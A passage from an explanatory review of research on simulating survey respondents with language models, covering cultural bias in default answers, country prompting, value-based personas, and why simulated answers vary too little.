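Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested the effect of translation on GPT-4o-mini's answers. They took questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study on whether acts such as divorce, tax cheating and the death penalty are justifiable, and asked the model each one ten times in every language the surveys used. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews in each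 language.

The model's answers differed considerably between languages, but this did not make them representative. They matched people's own answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries, and they made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the answers stayed close to the range typical of Western countries in every language. The model also condemned bribery and fare-dodging almost completely in every language, more strongly than people do. On political violence, however, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

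The results for language-only prompts in Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison support the same conclusion. These prompts shifted answers by between 0.11 and 0.14 on average, but only Gemini moved closer to people who took the survey in the prompt's language, and only slightly. The study's country prompts were all in the local language, so it can't show whether naming the country in English would have worked as well.

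### Why the default leans towards self-expression

Tao and colleagues suggested three causes but tested none of them: the English prompts, an unbalanced collection of training text, and the values of developers in the United States. Later results count against English prompts as the main cause, because translating the questions did not remove GPT-4o-mini's Western slant and had little effect on the four newer models.

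The evidence on training text is less clear. Nguyen and Ahmad argue against a simple version of this explanation because Qwen2.5, which its Chinese developer trained heavily on Chinese text, still leaned towards self-expression values. AceGPT had further training on Arabic text but was no closer to Arab countries. It landed nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, but that position depends on a neutral answer the researchers filled in for a missing one. They also questioned all the models in English, and a model can learn from a great deal of Chinese or Arabic text and still take most of its opinions from English text.

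Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages, this time in those languages. When asked to predict Arab respondents' answers, the Arabic model Jais gave answers slightly further from theirs than before, while the answers of all four general models moved closer. YandexGPT did worse than all four in Russian, and Airavata did about as well as Claude in Hindi. The specialised models are small, so their weaker results may be due more to limited ability than to their training text. Training the same model on two different mixtures of text would be a fairer test.

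Post-training may matter more than the original training text. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled the cultural content of datasets from several stages of training and found that explicit signs of culture decline sharply in post-training. This fits a model that has information about many countries but answers from a narrow position unless asked to do otherwise. The Jordan result also fits, since GPT-4o must already have had most of the relevant information to move so close when given only the country's name. But counting signs of culture in the data doesn't show how the data affected the model's answers.

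Developers also choose some values deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* explains that the company has a written constitution setting out the values it wants Claude to reflect. Principles that favour equality and freedom could lead a model to answer at the tolerant end of a scale, which would help explain Claude's answers on homosexuality. Tao and colleagues similarly suspect that training on human ratings made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3. To test either idea, researchers would have to ask one model the same questions before and after the relevant training.

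### Why naming a country can make the match worse

Country prompting failed for some countries because the model's default was already close to them. With prompting, GPT-4o's average distance from a country's actual position was 1.57. Finland was only 0.20 from the default, so prompting could have helped only by placing the model within 0.20 of Finland. This explains why prompting tended to make the match worse for countries near the default, but not why Finland's error after prompting was so much larger than average.

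Forced choices may explain part of the rest. In the earlier example, where a quarter of people worldwide trust strangers, changing from distrust to trust raises the standardized answer by 2.31. If trust had a weight of 0.3 on the horizontal component, this would move the persona by 1.81 × 0.3 × 2.31, or about 1.25 points. A persona moves that far all at once because it must choose one answer, whereas a country's average moves gradually as more people trust strangers. Averaging over ten wordings doesn't help if the persona gives the same answer each time.

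Asking for percentages avoids these jumps but doesn't remove every error. Taiwan was among the countries where country prompting most worsened GPT-4o's answers, and it was still among the least accurately placed when Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages in 2026. For Taiwan, at least, the models' information about the country seems to be wrong.

A model may also exaggerate how much a nationality should change its answers, which could produce stereotyped individuals as well as misplaced averages. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the prediction prompt barely helped GPT-5.4 with Britain, Canada and the United States, with gains of 0.010 to 0.025. It moved Qwen away from people's answers in all three countries, making about 40 per cent of its answers worse and improving only about a quarter. The researchers conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better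 than small ones. That fits the results, but they did not test it separately from the arithmetic, which also makes gains harder for countries close to the default.

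## Personas generated from combinations of survey values

Greco and colleagues fixed each persona's views on ten topics and let a language model choose a country to suit them. By contrast, a prompt that names only a country leaves the model to infer the persona's views. They had the model write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of views, then answer three questionnaires as each persona.

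### From ten variables to a character

The ten variables come from questions in the seventh wave of the WVS. Each has two to four levels, and several condense a block of survey questions. The last column shows one example level for each variable.

| Variable | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Very, quite, not very or not at all important | Very important |
| Child-rearing | Obedience and faith, independence and imagination, or no preference | Obedience and faith |
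| Contested acts, such as abortion and divorce | Never, sometimes or always justifiable | Never |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted, or they can't | Can't be trusted |
| Political participation | Active, passive (little more than voting) or none | Passive |
| National pride | Very, somewhat, not very or not at all proud | Very proud |
| Happiness | Very, rather, not very or not at all happy | Rather happy |
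| Gender roles | Egalitarian, moderate or traditional | Moderate |
| National priorities | Materialist, mixed or postmaterialist | Materialist |
| Tolerance of outgroups | High, moderate or low | Moderate |

Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 93,312 combinations.

The team gave each combination to GPT-OSS 20B. The prompt asked for a name, an age, an occupation and a plausible country, then a short biography, then one or two sentences on how each variable shows in the person's attitudes and daily life. Each of these sentences had to refer to its variable, and nothing could contradict the combination. The biography and the ten explanations averaged 421 words. For the example in the table, an invented profile in this format might include:

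> Maria Santos, 42, runs a small grocery in Cebu, Philippines. Religion is very important to her, and she goes to Mass before opening the shop. Because she thinks most people can't be trusted, she gives no credit to customers she doesn't know. She is very proud of being Filipino and follows the national basketball team.

To administer a questionnaire, the team put the whole profile in a new prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

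### Where the personas land on the cultural map

In the first test, each persona answered the ten questions behind the map, and the team converted the answers into coordinates with the usual formulas. The personas form a continuous cloud that extends far beyond the area where countries lie. When the map is divided into one-unit squares, 112 of them contain at least one persona. Without a persona in the prompt, the same model landed in the upper right, where positions are secular and self-expressive.

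Greco and colleagues reasonably attribute the wide spread to the variety expected among individuals, but the design would have produced a wide spread anyway, because every level of every variable occurs equally often. If 30 per cent of people are very happy, 55 per cent rather happy, 12 per cent not very happy and 3 per cent not at all happy, their answers, scored from 1 to 4, have a standard deviation of 0.72. Personas divided equally among the four levels have a standard deviation of 1.12, about 50 per cent larger, and are less happy on average.

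The design can also explain why the cloud sits slightly towards the secular end. Half the personas are not very proud of their country or not proud at all, and half consider religion unimportant, which makes them more secular than most people.

The team then searched each square for combinations of levels that were common among its personas. Trust and happiness dominated the results. In 21 squares, mostly towards the lower right, an average of 74 per cent of the personas were both very happy and trusting. In 15 squares towards the upper left, an average of 81 per cent were both not at all happy and distrustful. Each of these combinations describes only one in eight of all personas.

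The correlation between happiness and trust across the profiles is exactly zero, because each level of happiness occurs equally often with trust and with distrust. The pairs therefore can't show the "strong coupling" between trust and well-being that Greco and colleagues infer from them. They appear because the search looks at personas in the same place on the map. Suppose a persona's horizontal position were its happiness, from 1 to 4, plus 2 if it trusts people. The eight possible personas would score between 1 and 6, and only the very happy, trusting one would score 6. Any two answers that push a persona in the same direction will occur together at the edge of the map. The search therefore identifies the answers that move personas furthest, and trust probably stands out because its two options are far apart once standardized.

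A larger problem with this test is that the variables defining the personas overlap with the questions defining the map. Nine of the ten map questions have a counterpart among the variables:

- the importance of God (religion)
- abortion and homosexuality (contested acts)
- the autonomy index (child-rearing)
- petitions (political participation)
- the postmaterialist index (national priorities)
- national pride, happiness and trust, which have variables of their own

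Only respect for authority has no direct counterpart. If Maria's profile describes her as very proud to be Filipino and she then answers that she is very proud, her answer shows that the model followed its instructions, but not that it has any information about Filipinos or about how values go together. Personas with traditional answers therefore land in the traditional part of the map largely because their profiles already contain those answers.

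The positions still depend considerably on the model. The team repeated the analysis with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all three models produced a broad cloud with the same main pairings of trust and happiness. But GPT-OSS and Qwen placed the same combination an average of 1.42 points apart, and GPT-OSS and Llama placed it 1.78 points apart. Some of the difference may come from the broad levels, since "always justifiable" covers any survey answer from 8 to 10 and each model has to choose a number.

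A harder test would leave one variable out of the profile and check whether the model could infer it from the other nine. The question on respect for authority already allows a version of this test, in which researchers could compare the personas' answers to it with those of real people who answered the other questions similarly.

### Comparing the personas with human groups

The second test used outside data from *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which turned the seventh wave of the WVS into a benchmark with more than 20 million examples. Each example combines demographic details about a respondent, one of 239 value questions, and the respondent's answer. A model has to predict the answer from the demographic details.

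Greco and colleagues used a smaller set of 36 questions, three from each of twelve topics. They divided respondents by continent, urban or rural residence, and four levels of education. This made 48 groups, 46 of which had enough people. Each persona chose its continent, residence and education from a list before answering the questions. The team then compared the answers of all personas in each group with those of the respondents in the same group.

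They used the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance), which is how far the answers have to move on average to turn one response distribution into the other. The simplest way to calculate it is with running totals. In this invented example, people and personas rate the importance of leisure from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important).

| Answer | People | Personas | People, running total | Personas, running total | Gap |
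|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.4 of a step. Dividing by the three steps between 1 and 4 gives a distance of 0.13, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (everyone at opposite ends). Subtracting this from 1 gives a similarity of 0.87. Greco and colleagues write their formula without the division, but their scores would be implausibly good if they had left it out of the calculation.

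Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because it accounts for the order of the answers. If everyone in a group answers 1, a model that always answers 2 is nearly right, and one that always answers 10 is as wrong as possible. A measure that treats the answers as unrelated categories would score the two models equally.

The table gives the results for all three models. A close match is a distance below 0.2 for one question in one group. In each cell, the first figure weights all groups equally and the second weights them by number of personas.

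| Model | Average similarity | Close matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.79 / 0.81 | 57% / 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 / 0.80 | 52% / 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 / 0.80 | 52% / 56% |

Greco and colleagues describe this as strong overall alignment. However, a similarity of 0.8 is close to what guessing scores on this measure, because a guess spread evenly over the scale is never very far from any distribution. When Zhao and colleagues spread the answers to every question evenly over its options, the average distance from people's answers was 0.17, a similarity of 0.83, which is slightly above the personas' scores. They also found that always giving the group's most common answer scored 0.74 and that GPT-3.5 with demographic details scored 0.86.

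This comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues pooled respondents from all the groups, whereas Greco and colleagues treated each group separately. The benchmark's smaller set has only five human answers per group and question, and five people are a poor sample of a group such as university-educated city-dwellers in Asia. If a quarter of that group trusts strangers, five randomly chosen members may include nobody who does, or three people who do. A simulation with exactly 25 per cent trusting would be 0.16 away from the five answers on average, and would count as a close match only 66 per cent of the time. Guessing a 50-50 split would be 0.28 away on average.

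Small samples therefore lower the score of any method, including a perfect simulation or guessing. The personas may do better than guessing on these groups, but the published similarity doesn't show that they do. There is some reason for doubt, because the design makes half of all personas distrust people, the same share that an even guess would give. Ten of the 36 questions also come from the parts of the survey that the team used to define its variables, including happiness, trust and the importance of God.

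The scores for some groups are based on very few personas. The lowest similarity, 0.63, was for city-dwellers in Oceania with little or no schooling, a group with only one persona. Among the large groups, university-educated city-dwellers in North America had 69 per cent close matches, compared with 53 per cent for their European counterparts, though the two groups' average similarities differed by only 0.03.

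Another useful comparison would be the same model answering the 36 questions without a persona. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for demographic personas in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They gave two small models 31 WVS questions and up to eight facts about a real American respondent, including age, religion and income, then repeated the questions without those facts. Across more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question, the personas brought no clear overall improvement in how well the models matched respondents' real answers, and often made the match worse. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions but fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. Personas that state values may do better because they give a model more useful information, but this result shows why researchers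 should measure whether they do.

### Moral foundations

The third test was whether personas with different values also differ in their moral concerns. Moral Foundations Theory is meant to explain what moral judgements have in common across cultures and how they vary. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, distinguish six foundations. Care, equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution) concern how people treat individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity, known as the binding foundations, concern what holds a group together. Purity may be the least familiar to Western readers. Brahmins in India, for example, consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death.

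Atari and colleagues developed a questionnaire with six statements per foundation, using data from 25 populations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Greco and colleagues had every GPT-OSS persona rate all 36 statements. Of the variables the team linked to each foundation, the table shows the one that made the most difference to the average score.

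| Foundation | Variable | Low average | High average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | National pride | 2.77 (not at all proud) | 4.61 (very proud) |
| Purity | Religion | 2.55 (not at all important) | 4.09 (quite important) |
| Equality | National priorities | 1.81 (materialist) | 2.76 (postmaterialist) |
| Authority | Religion | 3.53 (not at all important) | 4.42 (very important) |
| Care | National priorities | 4.14 (materialist) | 4.82 (postmaterialist) |
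| Proportionality | National priorities | 4.19 (postmaterialist) | 4.82 (materialist) |

Greco and colleagues conclude that the binding foundations vary with culture, while care, equality and, to a lesser extent, proportionality appear not to. The figures support this best for loyalty and purity. Authority varies less with any one variable, but it varies with five of them, and their effects can add up. Equality differs by almost a full point between materialists and postmaterialists, which is evidence against the claim that it does not vary. Their conclusion relies partly on how many personas score 4 or more, and almost none do on equality, whatever their values. For care, most personas already score close to 5, so they have little room to differ.

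The choice of variables also favours the binding foundations, as Greco and colleagues acknowledge. National pride is close in meaning to loyalty, and religion to purity, but no variable describes how much a persona is troubled by others' suffering. Including a variable for compassion could well have made care vary more.

The team also built a second moral profile for each persona. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rated how strongly each of the scheme's 32 levels goes with each moral foundation, and the team averaged the ratings for the persona's ten levels. This profile differed substantially from the persona's own questionnaire answers. For each foundation, the team then searched for the variables whose ratings best reproduced those answers. The two profiles became more similar, which was to be expected because the search selects for similarity. Both profiles also come from models, so a close match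 would show that two models associate the same values with the same morals, not that people do.

Human data partly support the pattern. Atari and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which participants from Asia cared more about loyalty and purity than Western participants did, but only very slightly more about care, fairness and authority. The gap for authority was therefore closer to the gap for care than to the gaps for loyalty and purity, the other binding foundations. The evidence is weak because all the participants answered in English on an American academic website, and because a later study of 27 countries found that a short form of that older questionnaire lacked the measurement invariance needed for such comparisons.

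PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that, in the newer data, religious people scored higher on equality as well as on the three binding foundations. The search selected religion as one of the variables that best account for equality in the Llama personas, but not in the GPT-OSS or Qwen personas. This hints that GPT-OSS and Qwen lack a link between religion and equality that exists among people, but directly comparing religious and secular personas would be a better test. Results for the binding foundations were more consistent across models. In all three, the selected variables included national pride for loyalty and religion for purity and authority.

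### What equal weighting does to the results

Generating one persona for each combination suits an experiment on the model. Each variable is uncorrelated with the other nine, whereas among real people religion is correlated with age, schooling and much else. A researcher can therefore form 23,328 sets of four personas whose survey values differ only in religion and see how religion changes the model's answers about immigration, for example. But the model writes a new character for each combination, so making a persona devout may also move her from the Netherlands to Poland and give her a different job. Holding the rest of the biography fixed would keep such changes from affecting the comparison.

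The biographies the model generated were far from representative. It placed 17.5 per cent of the personas in the United States, 8.7 per cent in Poland and 0.2 per cent in China. Almost 99 per cent were between 30 and 49 years old, a fifth worked in education, and hardly any were outside the labour force. In the second test, 85 per cent of the personas included in the comparison chose the highest level of education, and fewer than 3 per cent placed themselves in Africa.

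Greco and colleagues caution that the link between a persona's values and its country comes from the model and may reflect stereotypes in its training data. None of the three tests compares personas with the country the model assigned them, so a persona labelled Dutch could be quite unlike Dutch people without affecting any score. A team of anthropologists reviewed a sample of the profiles for plausibility, but a plausible profile may still be unusual for its country. The researchers also note that they worked only in English, that the survey answers date from 2017 to 2022, and that survey questions capture only part of a culture.

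They also accept that some combinations are rare or implausible and that some of their patterns may come from the arithmetic of combining levels. In total, 7,776 personas, or one in twelve, consider religion very important and also consider contested acts such as abortion always justifiable. Such people exist, but a simulated population should contain them in the same proportion as the real population.

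The team suggests reweighting the personas to match how common each combination is. This is difficult to do directly because there are almost as many combinations as the survey wave's 94,728 participants. Most combinations would have no respondents, and for many others the weight would depend on one person. Researchers could instead estimate the weights from a statistical model of how the ten answers vary together, or start from real people's profiles, as Abels and colleagues did.

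## Personas built from the answers of real respondents

Greco and colleagues generated one persona for every combination of views, which made rare kinds of people as numerous as common ones. Abels and colleagues avoided this by building each value persona from the answers of one real WVS respondent, so the views that most Ghanaians hold are also common among Ghanaian personas. The answers of such personas can still vary too little, and a later study of 14,000 respondents found that a persona's stated values determine a model's answers far more strongly than the same values determine a person's.

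### From a survey record to a prediction

The personas start from the ten questions behind the cultural map. For every possible answer to each question, a language model writes one sentence beginning with "You". A respondent who has signed a petition might get a sentence such as "You have signed a petition, but you don't follow politics closely" (invented wording). To predict how Ghanaians would answer a further question, the researchers:

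1. draw a sample of Ghanaian respondents from the WVS
2. replace each respondent's ten answers with the matching sentences, which together form one persona
3. give the model the persona, tell it to answer as someone living in Ghana, and ask the question
4. read the probability of each answer option from the model
5. average these probabilities over all the personas

Suppose the question is how important religion is, from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all). One persona gives the four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The predicted response distribution for the pair is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 2.0.

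Abels and colleagues tested the method on 35 WVS questions outside the original ten, on topics from family and work to army rule and confidence in the courts. They chose nine countries and territories at the outer edge of the cultural map, where a model that gives much the same answers for everyone will do badly, and added the United Kingdom as a typical Western country. The twelve models came from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families.

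The researchers measured the mean absolute error. For each question, they divided the absolute difference between the predicted and real national means by the length of the scale, then averaged the results over all questions. If Ghanaians average 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the personas average 7.1, the error for that question is 0.9/9, or 0.10.

### How close the averages came

The table gives the errors Abels and colleagues reported, averaged over the twelve models. For the first column of results, the prompt asked for the answers of a typical human.

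| | No country named | Country prompting | Demographic personas | Value personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Iceland | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.097 |
| Sweden | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Japan | 0.152 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.112 |
| Taiwan | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.099 |
| Colombia | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.108 |
| Puerto Rico | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.159 | 0.117 |
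| Moldova | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Ghana | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.121 |
| Jordan | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| **All ten** | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.138 | 0.108 |

Value personas had the lowest average error for all twelve models. Their error was 30 per cent lower overall than that of country prompting, and they helped most where the models' default answers were worst. The gap in error between Jordan and the United Kingdom shrank from 0.089 with no country named to 0.039 with value personas. Country prompting made the answers for Iceland and Sweden less accurate, as it had moved GPT-4o's answers away from Finland's in Tao and colleagues' test.

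There were exceptions for individual models; Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, did better with demographic personas in the United Kingdom, Iceland, Sweden and Japan. The remaining errors are also large, since an error of 0.108 is almost a full point on a ten-point scale.

Some of the 35 questions were easy for these personas because they resemble the ten used to define the personas. Knowing how important God is to a persona helps predict how often it attends religious services, and knowing that it has signed a petition helps predict its answer about boycotts. But value personas beat country prompting on most of the 35 questions, including many that resemble none of the ten, so this overlap can't explain the whole gain.

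Abels and colleagues compared their personas only with other prompts, never with a statistical prediction from survey data, so their results don't show whether a language model was necessary. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, made that comparison for demographic personas, using two small models and 42 questions from the ESS in 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a persona's sex, age and birth year raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but adding further demographic details did not consistently improve it. Averaging the survey answers of neighbouring countries predicted national levels more accurately than any of the prompts. Value personas contain much better information than Wang's personas did, so they might predict national levels more accurately than the neighbours'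 average, but nobody has shown that they do.

Wang also found that when the prompt gave a scale only as numbers, the models sometimes read it backwards and ranked the countries in the wrong order. Labeling the two ends in words prevented this. Abels and colleagues used both words and numbers in their scales.

### What the descriptions contribute

The team also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they listed a respondent's ten questions and answers in the prompt instead of describing the person, the error rose substantially, even though the prompt contained the same information. Leaving out the nationality made predictions from raw answers and from demographic details much worse, but changed those from value personas only modestly. Ten descriptions of what someone values therefore seem to supply much of what a model would otherwise infer from the country's name.

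A model given the sentence "You think homosexuality is never justifiable" may answer every question like a stereotypical conservative. The team therefore told the model writing the sentences to guard against such inferences, for example by making clear that this opinion doesn't imply conservative views in general. Sentences without such clarifications gave significantly larger errors. Whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences made no significant difference.

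All ten questions reduced the error on average, but not everywhere. The postmaterialist index improved predictions considerably for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico. A researcher studying one country therefore can't assume every item will help.

A few personas per country captured much of the benefit because the random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the personas' predicted answers have a standard deviation of 0.2 of the scale, the mean of 25 of them is typically off by 0.2/√25, or 0.04, and the mean of 100 by 0.02. More personas can't remove an error that all of them share, such as a tendency to overstate trust in the police, so the improvement soon levels off.

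### Why the answers vary too little

Value personas gave more varied answers than country prompting did, but for all twelve models the variance was well below that of real respondents. Demographic personas also vary too little. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, the standard deviation of simulated Singaporeans' answers was on average only 24 per cent of that of real Singaporeans in the WVS. It was lower on every question, and came closest on homosexuality, at about 70 per cent of the real figure.

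The variance of a simulated sample has two parts:

total variance = variance between the personas' average answers + average variance within each persona's answers

Country prompting uses one persona for everyone, so there is no variation between personas. Value personas add some. The variation within a persona's answers is small for nearly any persona, because current models tend to put almost all the probability on a single option.

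Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how little a model's answers vary when a prompt is repeated. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 attempts, although it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of attempts. They also put American opinion questions to demographic personas, repeating each combination of persona and question 50 times, and 57 per cent of the combinations produced the same answer every time.

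Post-training appears to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, on five target distributions. After pre-training, an average of 24 per cent of its answers would have had to change to match the target. The figure rose at each later stage, to 44 per cent at the end. Training another model further on text without instructions did not have this effect. Pre-trained models also failed on some of the targets, so post-training worsens an existing weakness. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an American survey on economic questions, where pre-trained models were consistently better at answering as respondents, while post-trained ones were generally better at estimating the distribution directly.

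Most people give the same answer when asked a question twice, so a persona that does this can be realistic. But personas with similar descriptions all repeat the same answer, which is unrealistic because people with similar values often disagree.

### Widening the answers without moving the mean

The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, *T*. Temperature changes the model's probability for option *k* from *p*ₖ to a value proportional to *p*ₖ^(1/*T*), so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

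Raising the temperature also moves the mean. Suppose a persona gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, for a mean of 1.12. At *T* = 2 the probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and the mean rises to 1.41. As the temperature increases further, the three answers become equally likely and the mean approaches 2, regardless of the persona's values. Abels and colleagues found that lowering the temperature increased the error for every kind of prompt.

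Their correction multiplies each probability by a second factor that pulls the mean back:

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) exp(*β* *r*ₖ)

Here *r*ₖ is the number of the answer on the scale, and ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. A negative *β* favours low answers and a positive one favours high answers. A computer tries values of *β* until the new mean equals the original.

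Take a persona with *p* = (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) on the same scale. Its mean is 2.06 and its variance is 0.10.

| Step | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| *T* = 2 alone | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| *T* = 2 and *β* ≈ −0.145 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 2.06 | 0.30 |

At *T* = 2, each probability is replaced by its square root, then divided by the new total. The mean rises to 2.10, slightly away from the middle, because answer 3 gains more probability than answer 1. Multiplying the three probabilities by exp(−0.145 *r*ₖ), or about 0.87, 0.75 and 0.65, restores the mean, while the variance stays at three times its original value.

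The temperature has to come from human data. For each of the 35 questions, Abels and colleagues fitted it on the other 34, so the correction never used people's answers to the question it was correcting. The widened distributions matched the human ones much more closely, and the method was designed to leave the national averages unchanged.

The correction doesn't make the personas differ more from one another, because each keeps its old average. All the added variance lies within personas, so a persona becomes more likely to contradict itself if asked again. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to follow simulated people over time or relate their answers to each other, but little to someone who only wants the distribution of answers to one question. Bang and colleagues compared personas with Americans who answered the same questions ten days apart. With a higher temperature, life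 stories or instructions to be diverse, personas on one Qwen model gave answers that were only 33 to 59 per cent as stable as people's.

Correcting each question separately also leaves the combinations of answers wrong. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted simulated answers to match the human distribution for every question. The adjusted sample was closer to real respondents than one made by drawing each answer independently, but not as close as one from a simple statistical model, fitted to human data, that reproduces how the answers correlate.

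### Over-determined personas

A good simulation should contain as much disagreement as there is among real people with the same profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested whether personas do this in *Answering the persona, not the person*, using 14,000 ESS respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each respondent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini with 31 attributes: the country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and the person's answers to the 21 Schwartz items. Each persona then answered 15 attitude questions, one per prompt, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change and religion. The researchers compared its answers with the real person's answers to the same questions.

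The researchers then predicted the answers from the 31 attributes by regression, separately for people and for each model. They measured the variation that the profile explains on a common human scale:

explained variation = *R*² × variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers

*R*² is the share of the variance in a set of answers that the regression predicts. An *R*² of 1 would mean that the regression predicts all the variance in people's answers to a question.

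| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the profile explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variation | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| *R*² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |

Two personas with the same 31 attributes mostly agree, whereas two real people who share those attributes still give quite different answers. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The personas' answers to different questions were also too closely connected. People's 15 answers contained almost ten independent patterns by one measure, compared with about five for the models.

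Over-determination and low variety are separate faults, and either can occur without the other. On whether children should learn obedience, the profile alone produced 1.22 times as much variation in each model's answers as there is in total in people's answers. This is probably because the profile includes a Schwartz item on following rules. That item accounted for two thirds of the variation that GPT-5-mini's profiles explained on this question. People who value following rules are only somewhat more likely to hold strict views on child-rearing.

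The models relied on values in this way across most questions, especially when a value was close in meaning to the question. Values accounted for 37 per cent of the explained variation in people's answers, 53 per cent in Gemini's and 70 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. Country accounted for 32 per cent in people's answers, but only 14 per cent in Gemini's and 9 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. On personal responsibility for climate change, for example, country was the best predictor of people's answers, whereas both models relied mainly on how much the persona cared for nature.

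The resulting answers were close to the typical answer for a profile and far from the individual behind it. They correlated at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the real person's answers. The regression fitted to people's answers reached 0.44 with the same attributes, so the models did not even extract all the information the profile contained. (The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions.)

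Survey errors are unlikely to fully explain why people's answers are less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. Respondents misread questions and tick the wrong box, while a model does neither. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that on a typical question, such errors would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers to explain the whole difference, which is implausible for an established survey.

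Asking the same questions again didn't restore the missing differences. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between attempts was only 12 per cent of the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained. Removing the three most influential attributes for each question didn't help either. The profile then explained about half as much variation as before, but the answers became more uniform, with the share of personas giving the most common answer rising from 45 to 55 per cent.

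The exact figures may depend on the prompt and on the models, both of which date from 2025. The prompt was always in English, called the persona a "consumer", and listed the values immediately before the question, which may have increased their influence. But the pattern was very similar in both models, and it fits Bang and colleagues' finding that, in newer models, a persona's political party explains too much of its answers.

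### What a richer description can and can't add

Over-determined personas can still predict national averages, because individual differences cancel out across many people. Abels and colleagues claim accuracy only at that level. But an exaggerated link between a value and an opinion does not cancel out in a country where the value is unusually strong. Suppose each extra point of rule-following raises support for obedience by 0.2 points among people and by 0.5 among personas. A country one point above average on rule-following would then appear 0.5 points above average in support for obedience instead of 0.2. The risk of such errors is greatest for countries at the edge of the map.

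Widening the answers would not fix such an error or over-determination, because it leaves every persona's mean unchanged. If widening raised GPT-5-mini's total variation from 0.615 to the human level of 1, the profile would still explain 0.468 of it, compared with 0.192 among people. On obedience, widening could not match people's variation, because the variation between profiles alone already exceeds it.

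Adding more detail to the description does not reliably help. Suchecki and Florès cite a test of "digital twins", personas built from a particular person's earlier answers. Twins given 500 of those answers predicted new ones with an accuracy of 0.757, compared with 0.765 for twins given only demographic details. They also cite personas built from two-hour interviews that did better than demographic ones, so the kind of information may matter more than the amount. The hedged sentences that Abels and colleagues used might also reduce the influence of single values, but they did not measure how much of the variation their personas explained.

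Bang and colleagues instead added differences that the rest of the profile doesn't predict. Each of their American personas gets a level of interest in politics, a random set of priorities among six values, and lasting departures from its party's line, such as being somewhat more conservative than similar people on taxes. Personas with little interest in politics depart from it more often. The team then lowered the temperature, so that each persona answered consistently, and adjusted the totals to match published survey results. On the Qwen model, the answers were 95 per cent as stable as people's. When the team compared methods at equal stability, these personas came closest to the human correlations in all six combinations of survey and open model, though two human samples still matched each other more closely.

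### The need for survey data

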